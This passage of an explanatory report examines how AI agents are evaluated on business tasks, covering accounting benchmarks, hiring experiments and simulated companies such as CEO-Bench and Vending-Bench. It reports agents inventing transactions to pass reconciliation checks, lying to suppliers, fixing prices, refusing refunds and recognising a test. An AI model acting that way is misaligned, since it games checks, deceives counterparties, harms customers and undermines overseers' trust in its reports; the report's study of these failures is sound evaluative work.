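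If the models made a new error of 1% of the balances every month, always in the same direction, the errors would add up to about 12% over a year. A gap of more than 15% therefore suggests that the monthly errors were larger later in the year than in the first month, as would be expected if the models were building on their own mistakes. This evidence is weak because it comes from one company and the percentages are approximate.

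The models had to reconcile the ledger with outside records before moving on to the next month. They repeatedly passed this check while the books were getting worse. According to Penrose's explanation, as quoted in a forum thread, some models made the totals match by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones, although their instructions explicitly forbade this.

If the ledger showed $1,200 more than the bank because the model had failed to record a payment, an accountant would look for the payment. A model that invents a $1,200 expense also makes the two figures agree, but the next month then starts from a false record that has passed the check. Bookkeepers call this a "plug", and ACFE found forced or altered reconciliations in 7% of its fraud cases. The check was a proxy for correct books, and the models passed it without producing correct books. Plugging the difference also lengthened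 the discovery lag, because anyone who saw the mismatch would have known where to look.

### Newer bookkeeping agents

Models have improved much since then. *Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a year of bank and payment records from a small software business with about $20,000 in revenue. The agent asked several questions, including one about the opening balance, and produced a full set of reports in under six minutes. Its closing cash figure of $2,728.70 matched the actual accounts. Moriarity got the same result with a busier company, but acknowledges that the small firm's data were much easier than Penrose's.

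Models do worse on harder tests. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test that uses synthetic documents, the best of six models got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. The models' balance sheets also didn't always match their own journal entries, the individual records used to build a balance sheet.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 month-end tasks that accounting experts wrote for ten simulated companies, with deliberate traps in the files. In July, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. In the most common type of failure, the model had the necessary information but reasoned badly. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model might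 find a discrepancy early on and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry.

The scores have since risen. Mercor, which runs the test, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4% on its results page, *APEX Benchmarks*. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so the scores aren't directly comparable with July's. The best models still complete only a small share of tasks in full on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The tasks are difficult by design, so these figures don't show how often models make mistakes on ordinary invoices.

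Each company in this test is also frozen at a single month-end, so a mistake in one closing can't affect the next, and the scores can't be used to tell whether newer models would avoid the decline that Penrose found. Research on document editing provides closer evidence. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had 19 models carry out long series of edits in 52 professional fields. The errors were few but severe, and they compounded without warning to the user. Even the best models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end, though both are now several releases old. Researchers have also used simulated start-ups to study how early decisions affect later ones.

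An ordinary program may be better than an AI agent at finding mistakes that a fixed rule can describe. Theodoro and Theodoro planted defects in the tax records of invented companies and compared AI agents with a program that read the scanned documents and applied accounting rules. With clean scans, the program's missed defects and false alarms cost an average of R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. With poor scans, the program had trouble reading the pages, so its average cost rose to R$4,937, compared with R$5,986 for the best agent.

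In a later round with 60 new companies, Theodoro and Theodoro tried two ways of combining a model with the program. In the first, the model only transcribed the pages and the rules made the judgments. In the second, an agent added its own findings to those of the rules. The first method cost less in 54 companies and never cost more. The agent found nine real defects that the rules had missed, but it also raised 123 false alarms. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory. Also, a program can catch only the kinds of mistake for which someone has written a rule.

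## Judging decisions that have no clear right answer

A double payment is a mistake even if nobody finds it, and an auditor who finds one can prove it. A department head who chose one of five candidates may never know whether the choice was right, because nobody sees how the other four would have done, luck affects the outcome, and people disagree about what the job needed.

### The applicants nobody hired

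The employer that Hogarth and colleagues describe never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. They showed that results produced by past human decisions limit what anyone can learn about making different decisions. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias. If a hospital gives the definitive test only to patients who look ill, its diagnosis figures leave out people who looked well but were ill.

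The same gap affects a lot of office work. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring, credit, child welfare assessment, financial auditing and content moderation among the fields where researchers have found it. Tax inspectors, for instance, find out whether a return was honest only if they decide to audit it.

A poor rule can look accurate under these conditions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 identical vacancies, and 800 of them would do the job well. The company uses a screening rule that favours confident speakers, with these results:

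| | Would do the job well | Would do it badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Rejected | 725 | 175 | 900 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The rule is worse than drawing lots, which would have given the company about 80 successful employees out of 100 instead of 75. But the company sees only the first row, where three-quarters of its new employees succeed, so the rule seems to work. Even the figure of 725 good applicants rejected wouldn't look alarming by itself, because with 100 vacancies the company had to reject at least 700 anyway. To see that the rule is bad, the company would have to compare it with drawing lots, and it can't do that from its own records, however long it waits.

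An AI model trained on such records has the same gap. If recruiters always turned down people with a two-year break in employment, the model has no example of such a person doing the job. It has to extrapolate from other people, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the result may be wrong.

Records can also mislead when recruiters know something that the files leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who has information that the algorithm lacks. In hiring, recruiters may have accepted a few people with long career breaks because each explained the break convincingly in person. If those few did well, a model trained only on the files may treat breaks as irrelevant.

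Disagreement between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes, and Lakkaraju and colleagues built their method on it. Suppose a company assigns applicants to recruiters at random, and one recruiter hires 30 in every 100 while another hires ten. The company can see how the lenient recruiter's hires perform, including many whom the strict recruiter would have rejected. To test a new rule that would accept ten in every 100, the company can use the rule to pick the top third of the lenient recruiter's hires, then compare their results with those of the strict recruiter's hires. The company still can't learn how applicants whom every recruiter rejects would have performed.

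One-off decisions are even harder to judge. A company that merges its sales and marketing departments can't compare its results with those of an otherwise identical company that kept them separate.

### Results that owe much to luck

In 2001, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether company boards pay executives only for what they contribute. They looked at oil companies, whose chief executives don't control the world price of oil, and found that executives earned more when a high oil price lifted the whole industry's profits. They called this pay for luck. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* describes a repeat of the test almost twenty years later. Executives' pay at US oil and gas companies still closely followed the oil price, even though the share of pay that depended on performance had nearly doubled.

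Economists disagree about why boards raise the pay of lucky chief executives. An early explanation was that executives bend the pay-setting process in their favour. Another is that good luck makes an executive more attractive to other employers, so the board has to pay more to keep them. Amore and Schwenen's *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* found some support for the second explanation. Lucky chief executives moved to new companies at higher pay, and they tended to join companies that few financial analysts follow. A board that raises a lucky executive's pay may therefore be responding sensibly to other employers who have misread the executive's record.

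Researchers also disagree about whether executives keep the gains from good luck while escaping the losses from bad luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 versions of the analysis and found no such asymmetry. Andreani, Ellahie and Shivakumar, in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found one when they studied the one-off gains and losses that a 2017 change in US tax law caused for companies. The less visible companies in their sample also paid their chief executives more for these windfalls. Neither result removes the original problem, because even symmetrical pay for luck rewards and punishes people for things they didn't do.

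A simple model shows how long it can take to separate skill from luck. Suppose that managers' skill stays constant, that each year's luck is independent of the last, and that luck varies k times as much as skill (comparing their standard deviations). After n years, the share of a manager's lead over the average that one should credit to skill is:

n / (n + k²)

If k is 3, the share is 10% after one year, so a manager whose division beat the average by $10 million that year should expect credit for $1 million of it. The share reaches 50% after nine years and 80% after 36, which is most of a career.

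An AI agent could in principle supply results faster, because copies of it could run 36 branches for one year. That would be as informative as 36 years of one branch only if the branches' luck were independent, but a recession would hit them all at once. Comparing the branches with competitors in the same market removes some of this shared luck. Boards could likewise compare oil executives with one another, but the evidence on pay suggests that many don't, or don't do so fully.

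### When people want different things from a decision

Even knowing all the results of a decision would not always settle whether it was right. If a call-centre worker leaves after three months for a better job, the employer has wasted the money it spent on training, but the worker has done well. If merging two departments cuts costs by a tenth but makes customers wait twice as long, people who agree on both figures can still disagree about whether the merger succeeded.

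When a decision has no clear right answer, there is no ground truth until someone with authority chooses an aim. That choice often turns vague hopes into something people can count, but it also leaves things out. A recruitment company in the Philippines made such a choice, which let researchers test an AI interviewer against it.

### An experiment with AI interviewers

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. It judges its hiring by whether people start the job and stay for at least a month. This standard is low, but retention matters because, by some US estimates, up to 60% of workers in the industry leave each year. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with the company to compare human recruiters with an AI system that interviews applicants by phone.

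The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. A random draw assigned 40,103 of these to the AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human one, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. The AI disclosed at the start of each call that it was an AI and followed the same question guide as the recruiters. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

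| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Applicants who started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Share of those who started who stayed a month | 82% | 82% |

AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people who lasted a month. The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows where the gain came from. More applicants got offers, and more of those who accepted started work (73% compared with 69%). People who started work were equally likely to stay in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but the paper gives that figure for people who accepted an offer.

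When asked to predict the result, 48% of the company's own recruiters expected AI interviews to lower retention and only 13% expected them to raise it. They may have been wrong partly because the AI covered more topics, a median of nine per interview in the transcripts compared with the recruiters' five. But about 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical failures cut short another 7%. AI interviews didn't speed up hiring either. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to review conversations they hadn't held themselves.

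Because chance alone decided who faced the AI, the group with human interviewers shows roughly what would have happened if humans had interviewed the AI group instead. This supplies the missing alternative, at least for the choice of interviewer. The large numbers also average out most of the luck in individual cases.

The draw did not decide who was hired, however. About nine in ten applicants received no offer, and nobody knows how they would have done. A company can also raise its offer rate by lowering its standards, so the higher rate is not a benefit in itself. The retention figures are some reassurance that this didn't happen, but a person can stay for a month and be bad at the work. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline, which fills part of that gap. The results still come from one company, one labour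 market and one type of job, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, also thinks that the present technology best suits structured jobs with many applicants. A company choosing a head of department could not test its method in the same way, because it cannot repeat the choice thousands of times.

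Offering job applicants a choice of interviewer shows how aims can conflict. Most applicants who were given the choice picked the AI, and those who did had somewhat lower test scores on average. Jabarian and Reshidi used these data to model what happens when companies offer the choice, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. If a company ignores which interviewer people chose, it hires more people overall, including more unsuitable ones, so workers gain and the company loses. If it secretly treats the choice as evidence about ability, the company and the strongest applicants gain while weaker applicants lose. The model can estimate the size of each effect, but whether offering a choice is good policy depends on whose gains matter, which the model can't estimate.

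### Predicting late results from early ones

An employer who cares about the next two years can treat one month's retention as a proxy measure. The difficulty is knowing how much a change in the proxy is worth. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to calculate this by combining several early measures into one prediction. Suppose a company wants to know whether AI interviews will increase the share of new employees who stay for two years, but it has only three months of results. It would proceed as follows:

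1. Run an experiment that assigns applicants to AI or human interviewers at random, and record some early measures, such as whether each new employee passes probation and how their supervisor rates them out of ten.
2. Take older personnel records that contain the same early measures and also show who stayed for two years.
3. Use the older records to work out a formula that predicts staying from the early measures. This prediction is the surrogate index.
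4. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

In a simple case, the older records might show that passing probation adds 40 percentage points to the chance of staying two years, and that each extra point in the rating adds five percentage points. If AI interviews raise the share who pass probation by five percentage points and the average rating by 0.2, the estimated effect on staying is 0.05 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or three percentage points. The weights come from the older records, so nobody has to guess how important each measure is.

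The method needs a fair comparison between the two groups, which the random draw provides. The early measures must also capture the interviewer's whole effect on the final result, so that once one knows a person's early measures and background, knowing which interviewer they had does not improve the prediction. This assumption would fail if the AI described the night shifts more honestly and fewer people therefore left in their second year, with no difference in probation or ratings. Finally, the link between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the experiment. Records from a recession, when few people change jobs, would make the method overestimate how many people stay. Data of this kind cannot test these assumptions jointly, because they include no one whose interviewer and final result are both known.

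Athey and colleagues checked the method on a programme whose final results were already known. In the late 1980s, researchers ran a randomised trial of a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work, and followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set Riverside's long-term results aside and tried to predict them from its early results, using a formula built from records from three other places.

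With six quarters of early results, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, which was close to the true figure and available after a year and a half instead of nine years. With only one quarter, it gave 1.1. Averaging the effect over the first six quarters would have given 11.7, nearly twice the true figure, because the effect faded later. The index allowed for this fading because the older records showed how much early employment usually lasts.

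Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough, and one was far too few, only because they had nine years of results to compare them with. They suggest building a library of proxies that have worked in past studies, so that later studies of similar programmes can rely on them. As with the insurers' method, frequent changes of AI model would make this harder, because a proxy that worked for one model's decisions may not work for the next model's.

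In advertising, clicks can fail as a proxy for sales. People who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in the product, so old records show that clicks predict purchases. Suppose that 100 clicks usually lead to five sales. A new advertisement with a misleading headline attracts 300 clicks, so a formula based on the old records predicts 15 sales. But the extra 200 people only wanted to know what the headline meant, and sales stay at five. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error because these people soon leave.

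This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The clicks were informative as long as nobody was trying to produce them. An agent told to raise clicks will try many headlines and keep those that work, so it is likely to find misleading ones even if nobody intended it to. An office that judges a recruiting agent on three-month ratings takes the same risk, because the agent can raise the ratings by favouring people who make a good first impression.

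### Why strong rewards can damage unmeasured work

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with a debate about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

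In a simple version, a customer service manager divides the week between closing complaints, which the company can count, and coaching staff, which it can't. The company needs both, so let the value of the week be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The manager doesn't mind working 40 hours for a fixed salary and will divide them as the company asks. Twenty hours on each gives a value of 400.

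Now the company pays a bonus for each complaint closed. An hour of complaints earns extra money and an hour of coaching earns nothing, though both are equally tiring. The manager spends every hour on complaints and perhaps works 45 hours. The value of the week falls to zero, even though the manager is working harder and the company's figures are better than ever. In this version the company does best to pay no bonus, even if it can count complaints perfectly.

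The result is so extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same hours and the company gets nothing without coaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general rule for the size of the reward:

best reward = (value of measured work − value of unmeasured work that it displaces) / (1 + an allowance for risk)

If another hour on complaints is worth $50 but displaces half an hour of coaching worth $80 an hour, the company should base the reward on the net gain of $10. If it displaces 45 minutes, the result is a net loss of $10, and the company should not reward the measured work. If closing complaints makes coaching easier, so that managers do more of it, the best reward is larger.

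Fast-food chains seem to follow this logic. Franchisees own their restaurants, pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, so they have a strong reason to sell. They also bear the loss if they neglect the restaurant. Managers of chain-owned restaurants do nearly identical work but typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The chain would find it hard to measure the harm if these managers neglected the restaurant's building or reputation to sell more this month.

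### How far the model fits an AI agent

Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a human worker who gets tired, wants money and dislikes a risky income. An AI agent draws no salary and can work more hours if its owner pays for more computing time. A company could let it spend 40 hours on complaints and another 40 on coaching notes. The model depends on the worker's limited attention. That limit is looser for an agent, but it still exists because developers often restrict the time or computing an agent may use on a task.

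Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the same problem can arise even if the worker is indifferent to risk, as long as the employer can't observe the full value of the work.

The closest parallel to a bonus is a model's training score, which doesn't directly reward the qualities it leaves out. If those qualities take extra steps and the score favours short solutions, training will tend to remove them, much as the bonus removed coaching. But qualities that tend to accompany good scores will improve without anyone measuring them. METR suspected that this was happening when its coding agent made some progress on documentation and code quality that the tests didn't cover. Whether measured and unmeasured qualities compete or help each other therefore matters as much for agents as for people, and it probably differs from task to task.

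Once trained and deployed, an agent may resemble the manager on a fixed salary. It usually earns nothing for closing one more complaint, and it will divide its effort as instructed. The comparison fails if training has taught the model to look for what a grader would reward, as Højmark and colleagues found in late versions of an OpenAI model. Such an agent may behave as though the company had offered a bonus. This reasoning is an analogy from a model of human effort, and experiments on agents are needed to show how large the effects are.

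Holmstrom and Milgrom also make a suggestion that doesn't depend on fatigue or money. They show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and reward only the first strongly. A company could likewise give an agent the tasks that are easiest to measure and leave the rest to its staff. It would have to accept that the staff's work would look unproductive on any chart of measured output.

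### Human managers are hard to judge too

A reasonable objection is that these problems are not unique to AI. Companies have always hired people without learning how the rejected applicants would have performed. Boards still pay executives more when the price of oil rises, and Kahneman continued to trust his assessments of officer candidates despite figures showing that they predicted performance poorly. If a company accepts such judgments from people, it seems unfair to demand proof from an AI agent.

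The objection is right that an agent doesn't need to be demonstrably correct to be worth using, only better than the people or procedures it would replace. The interview experiment made this comparison, and the AI did better on the company's chosen measures than most recruiters had predicted. Some tests are also easier to run on an agent than on a person. A company can give an agent the same application twice to see whether the answer changes, alter only the applicant's name, or run the agent on a thousand old files overnight. A human recruiter would remember the first application and lose interest well before finishing a thousand files.

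These tests reveal inconsistency and some kinds of bias, but they can't supply the missing results. An agent may reject the same good applicant every time. A group of human recruiters has an advantage here because its members disagree. In the Philippine experiment, 131 recruiters assessed applicants, and their offer rates varied considerably. When asked whether the interview or the test scores mattered more to their decisions, 33% said the interview, 4% said the test scores and 63% said both mattered equally. Some of the variation in offer rates may reflect differences between regions or vacancies, but where it reflects differences in judgment, one recruiter will hire people whom another would have turned down.

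Jabarian and Henkel regard variation between human interviewers as noise and its removal as a main advantage of AI. They are probably right when it comes to gathering information. But if a single agent also made the decisions, removing the variation would eliminate the evidence that the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues depends on. Nobody would hire applicants below the agent's threshold, so the company would have to hire some of them deliberately to keep learning whether the threshold was right.

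## Simulated companies with delayed consequences

Researchers can rerun a simulated company to see how a different decision would have turned out, which isn't possible with a real one. The designer writes the rules for how customers and competitors behave, so knows things a real manager could only guess, such as how satisfied each customer is. Researchers can also see a bad decision lead to a loss months later in simulated time without waiting months themselves. A simulated market can react to what the agent does, unlike the real company's past records used in AccountingBench.

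### A start-up that runs for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of an invented software company called NovaMind. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent writes programs that call 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, paying for product development and customer support, researching the market and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables covering subjects including orders, payments and support tickets.

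NovaMind's potential customers fall into 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at a given price. The agent can't see either of these or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer all three from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

Suppose the agent stops paying for customer support. Cash improves the same day, but unresolved problems then build up and lower the quality that customers experience. Each customer reconsiders the subscription only on a monthly billing day, and cancels if no plan is good enough for its price, so the cancellations arrive over the following weeks. Each cancellation damages NovaMind's reputation with similar customers, so fewer of them sign up, and some of the damage spreads to related groups.

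Satisfaction also changes slowly, because the simulator blends each day's experience with earlier ones:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × (quality experienced − quality expected at that price)

If λ were 0.9, satisfaction would take about a week to fall halfway to its new level after a sudden drop in quality. Meanwhile, competitors launch better products and customers come to expect more. The agent receives figures on the economy only after a delay. When sales fall, it has to work out whether the cause is a decision it made two months ago or something that happened last week.

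### Most runs ended in bankruptcy

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with.

| | Bankruptcies | Cash at the end of the best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million | 294 |
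| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 | $64,000 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 3 | $60,000 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 of 3 | $54,000 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 3 | $38,000 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 | 401 |
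| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | None | 156 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 3 | None | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | None | 136 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | None | 36 |
| Rule-based program | None | $15.76 million | 500 (one run) |

The cash column overstates how well the models would do for a real owner, because it shows the best of three runs and an owner gets only one. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its runs, so its average over three was about $3.8 million. Fable 5's average survival implies that its one failed run lasted until about day 385, so an owner who judged that run after a year would have seen a company that was still trading. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through one run, but it ended the only run it completed with $33,000.

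Early losses were also a poor guide to the final result. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 because the agent was paying for development, advertising and computing capacity. An owner who judged the agent by its cash balance might have dismissed it that month and missed out on the eventual $12.63 million.

The final score is cash on day 500, which doesn't reflect whether the company has a future, although a buyer would pay much more for a company that does. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of its best run. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the last week.

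### What the rule-based program had that the agents did not

The program at the bottom of the table uses no AI. It sets three prices at the start and never changes them. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one group of customers and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. Once a week it adjusts computing capacity to match recent use. It ignores social media, does no market research and makes no deals with large customers.

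The comparison isn't strong enough to show that agents overreact to noisy results or that a firm would do better to pick a plan and stick to it. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program for the full 500 days and reported the best one. They tested it on the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, that they had used to choose it. The program also looked up the best advertising channel in a table that the agents couldn't see. In effect, the program started with the late feedback that makes the task hard.

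The ranking also changed between versions of the study. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes an earlier version, in which Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, all above the program's $15.76 million. In the July 2026 version, no model beats the program. The bankruptcies are stronger evidence than the comparison with the program, but all 48 runs used one seed and none tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

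### How much of the difficulty comes from delay

Every simulated week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts from the first four weeks with the company's actual cash. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run. This suggests that the stronger models understood better how today's spending would affect next month's cash. But the comparison covers only five models, and four weeks is about one billing cycle, which is too short for most of the damage from a lost reputation to appear.

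Because the researchers knew the true effect of every advertising channel, they could also measure how much of the budget agents spent on the best channel for each customer group. Random spending would put 20% there. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 put in more than that, and the three weak models put in less. A real company couldn't calculate this score because it wouldn't know for certain which channel is best.

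In a simulation shortened to 50 days, no model that Chen and colleagues tested finished with more than it started with. The shorter simulation should have been easier if the long horizon were the only problem. The agents knew they had only 50 days, so they could have kept their investments small. Their losses therefore suggest that they make poor everyday decisions as well as poor long-term ones.

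A short run, however, may end before an investment pays off. The rule-based program would spend about $333,000 on development and advertising in its first 50 days. That spending helped it earn $15.76 million over 500 days but might well have shown a loss on day 50. The short version therefore requires less long-range planning and offers less opportunity to make money.

In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, the task also became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor. They varied the competition, the length of the run and the software around the model, but not the delay. A cleaner test of the delay's effect would keep the 500 days but let unhappy customers cancel at once, so that any improvement would come from faster feedback.

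The software around the model made a large difference to the results. In the main experiment, a simple program gave the model a terminal and cleared its history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes. Chen and colleagues then ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular products for programmers. Both models acted much less often per simulated day and ended up with less money than they had with the simple program. The researchers suspect the cause was the products' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering. A score therefore reflects both the model and its software, and a firm that changes either one can't assume that the old results still apply.

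The weekly clearing makes delayed consequences harder to trace. An agent that loses customers in week 20 can connect the loss to a decision in week 12 only if its notes or the database record that decision. The reason for the decision is lost unless the agent wrote it down.

### A vending machine for a year

*Vending-Bench 2* tests how well AI agents run a smaller business, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, for a year. Andon Labs, which studies AI agents by having them run businesses, starts each agent with $500. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at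 the end of the year, averaged over five runs, or six in newer tests.

The balances below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for later results, a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
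| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Epoch AI reports an estimate from Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, nearly four times the highest balance here, though no person earned that amount.

The test requires an agent to keep working for a long time more than it requires the agent to wait for a payoff. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the best models work at a steady rate throughout. But once an agent has found decent suppliers and popular products, it can repeat the same profitable cycle of restocking and selling. Chen and colleagues contrast this with their own simulation, where the agent must spend heavily for weeks before it earns anything back.

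They also criticise the simulated suppliers, which are language models and may reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. According to Claude World, the agent had been buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier, yet the message won it a 40% discount. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Real wholesalers fall for bluffs too, but they would notice within a few months that the promised orders weren't coming. For this reason, CEO-Bench uses fixed rules to decide nearly everything, including whether a product's quality justifies its price.

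Another weakness is that a model may recognise the test. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the research paper about Vending-Bench and how the benchmark sets prices and demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its low score, but the score still partly reflects the model's guesses about the test. The same model might take larger risks in a shop it believed was real.

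### Harms that the final balance leaves out

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored separately. In July 2026, Andon Labs put Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a simulated head office, which acknowledged every report but took no action.

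Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces and refunded customers only $8.54 over the six games. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

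In an earlier case of similar conduct, Futurism reports, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing agreement, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes because avoiding refunds had saved hundreds of dollars.

Refusing a refund raises the company's balance at once. In a real business, the customer might dispute the card payment, warn other people or complain to a regulator months later. Suppose refusing refunds saves $300 a year but carries a 10% chance of a $5,000 penalty. The expected cost of $500 makes it a bad policy, but in a simulation that ends before any penalty, it looks like good management. Price-fixing can go undetected for years and cost far more. Training models on the final balance would teach them to ignore such harms.

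Misconduct doesn't explain the whole ranking. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any earlier model without lying to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times, although it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. It made less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, but rejecting price-fixing can't account for the difference, because a lone agent has no rivals to fix prices with.

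The agents' instructions said that only the final balance would count, and no real customer lost money. The agents might behave differently with real customers or if told to obey the law. But real firms also give agents financial targets and may not mention refunds, and a model that has learned to maximise one number may still do so in such a job.

A simulation can instead score several aims together. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) had agents based on GPT-5 manage 20 projects by dividing up the work, assigning it to simulated workers and checking progress. The agents could finish the work, keep to the rules or finish quickly, but they struggled to do all three at once. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so current models may do better. To score the agents, the designers had to decide how much each aim was worth, which managers in real companies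 often disagree about. Chen and colleagues avoided a similar problem by reducing NovaMind's product to a single number for quality, because they had found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing the product.

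## Real shops, cafés and online businesses run by AI

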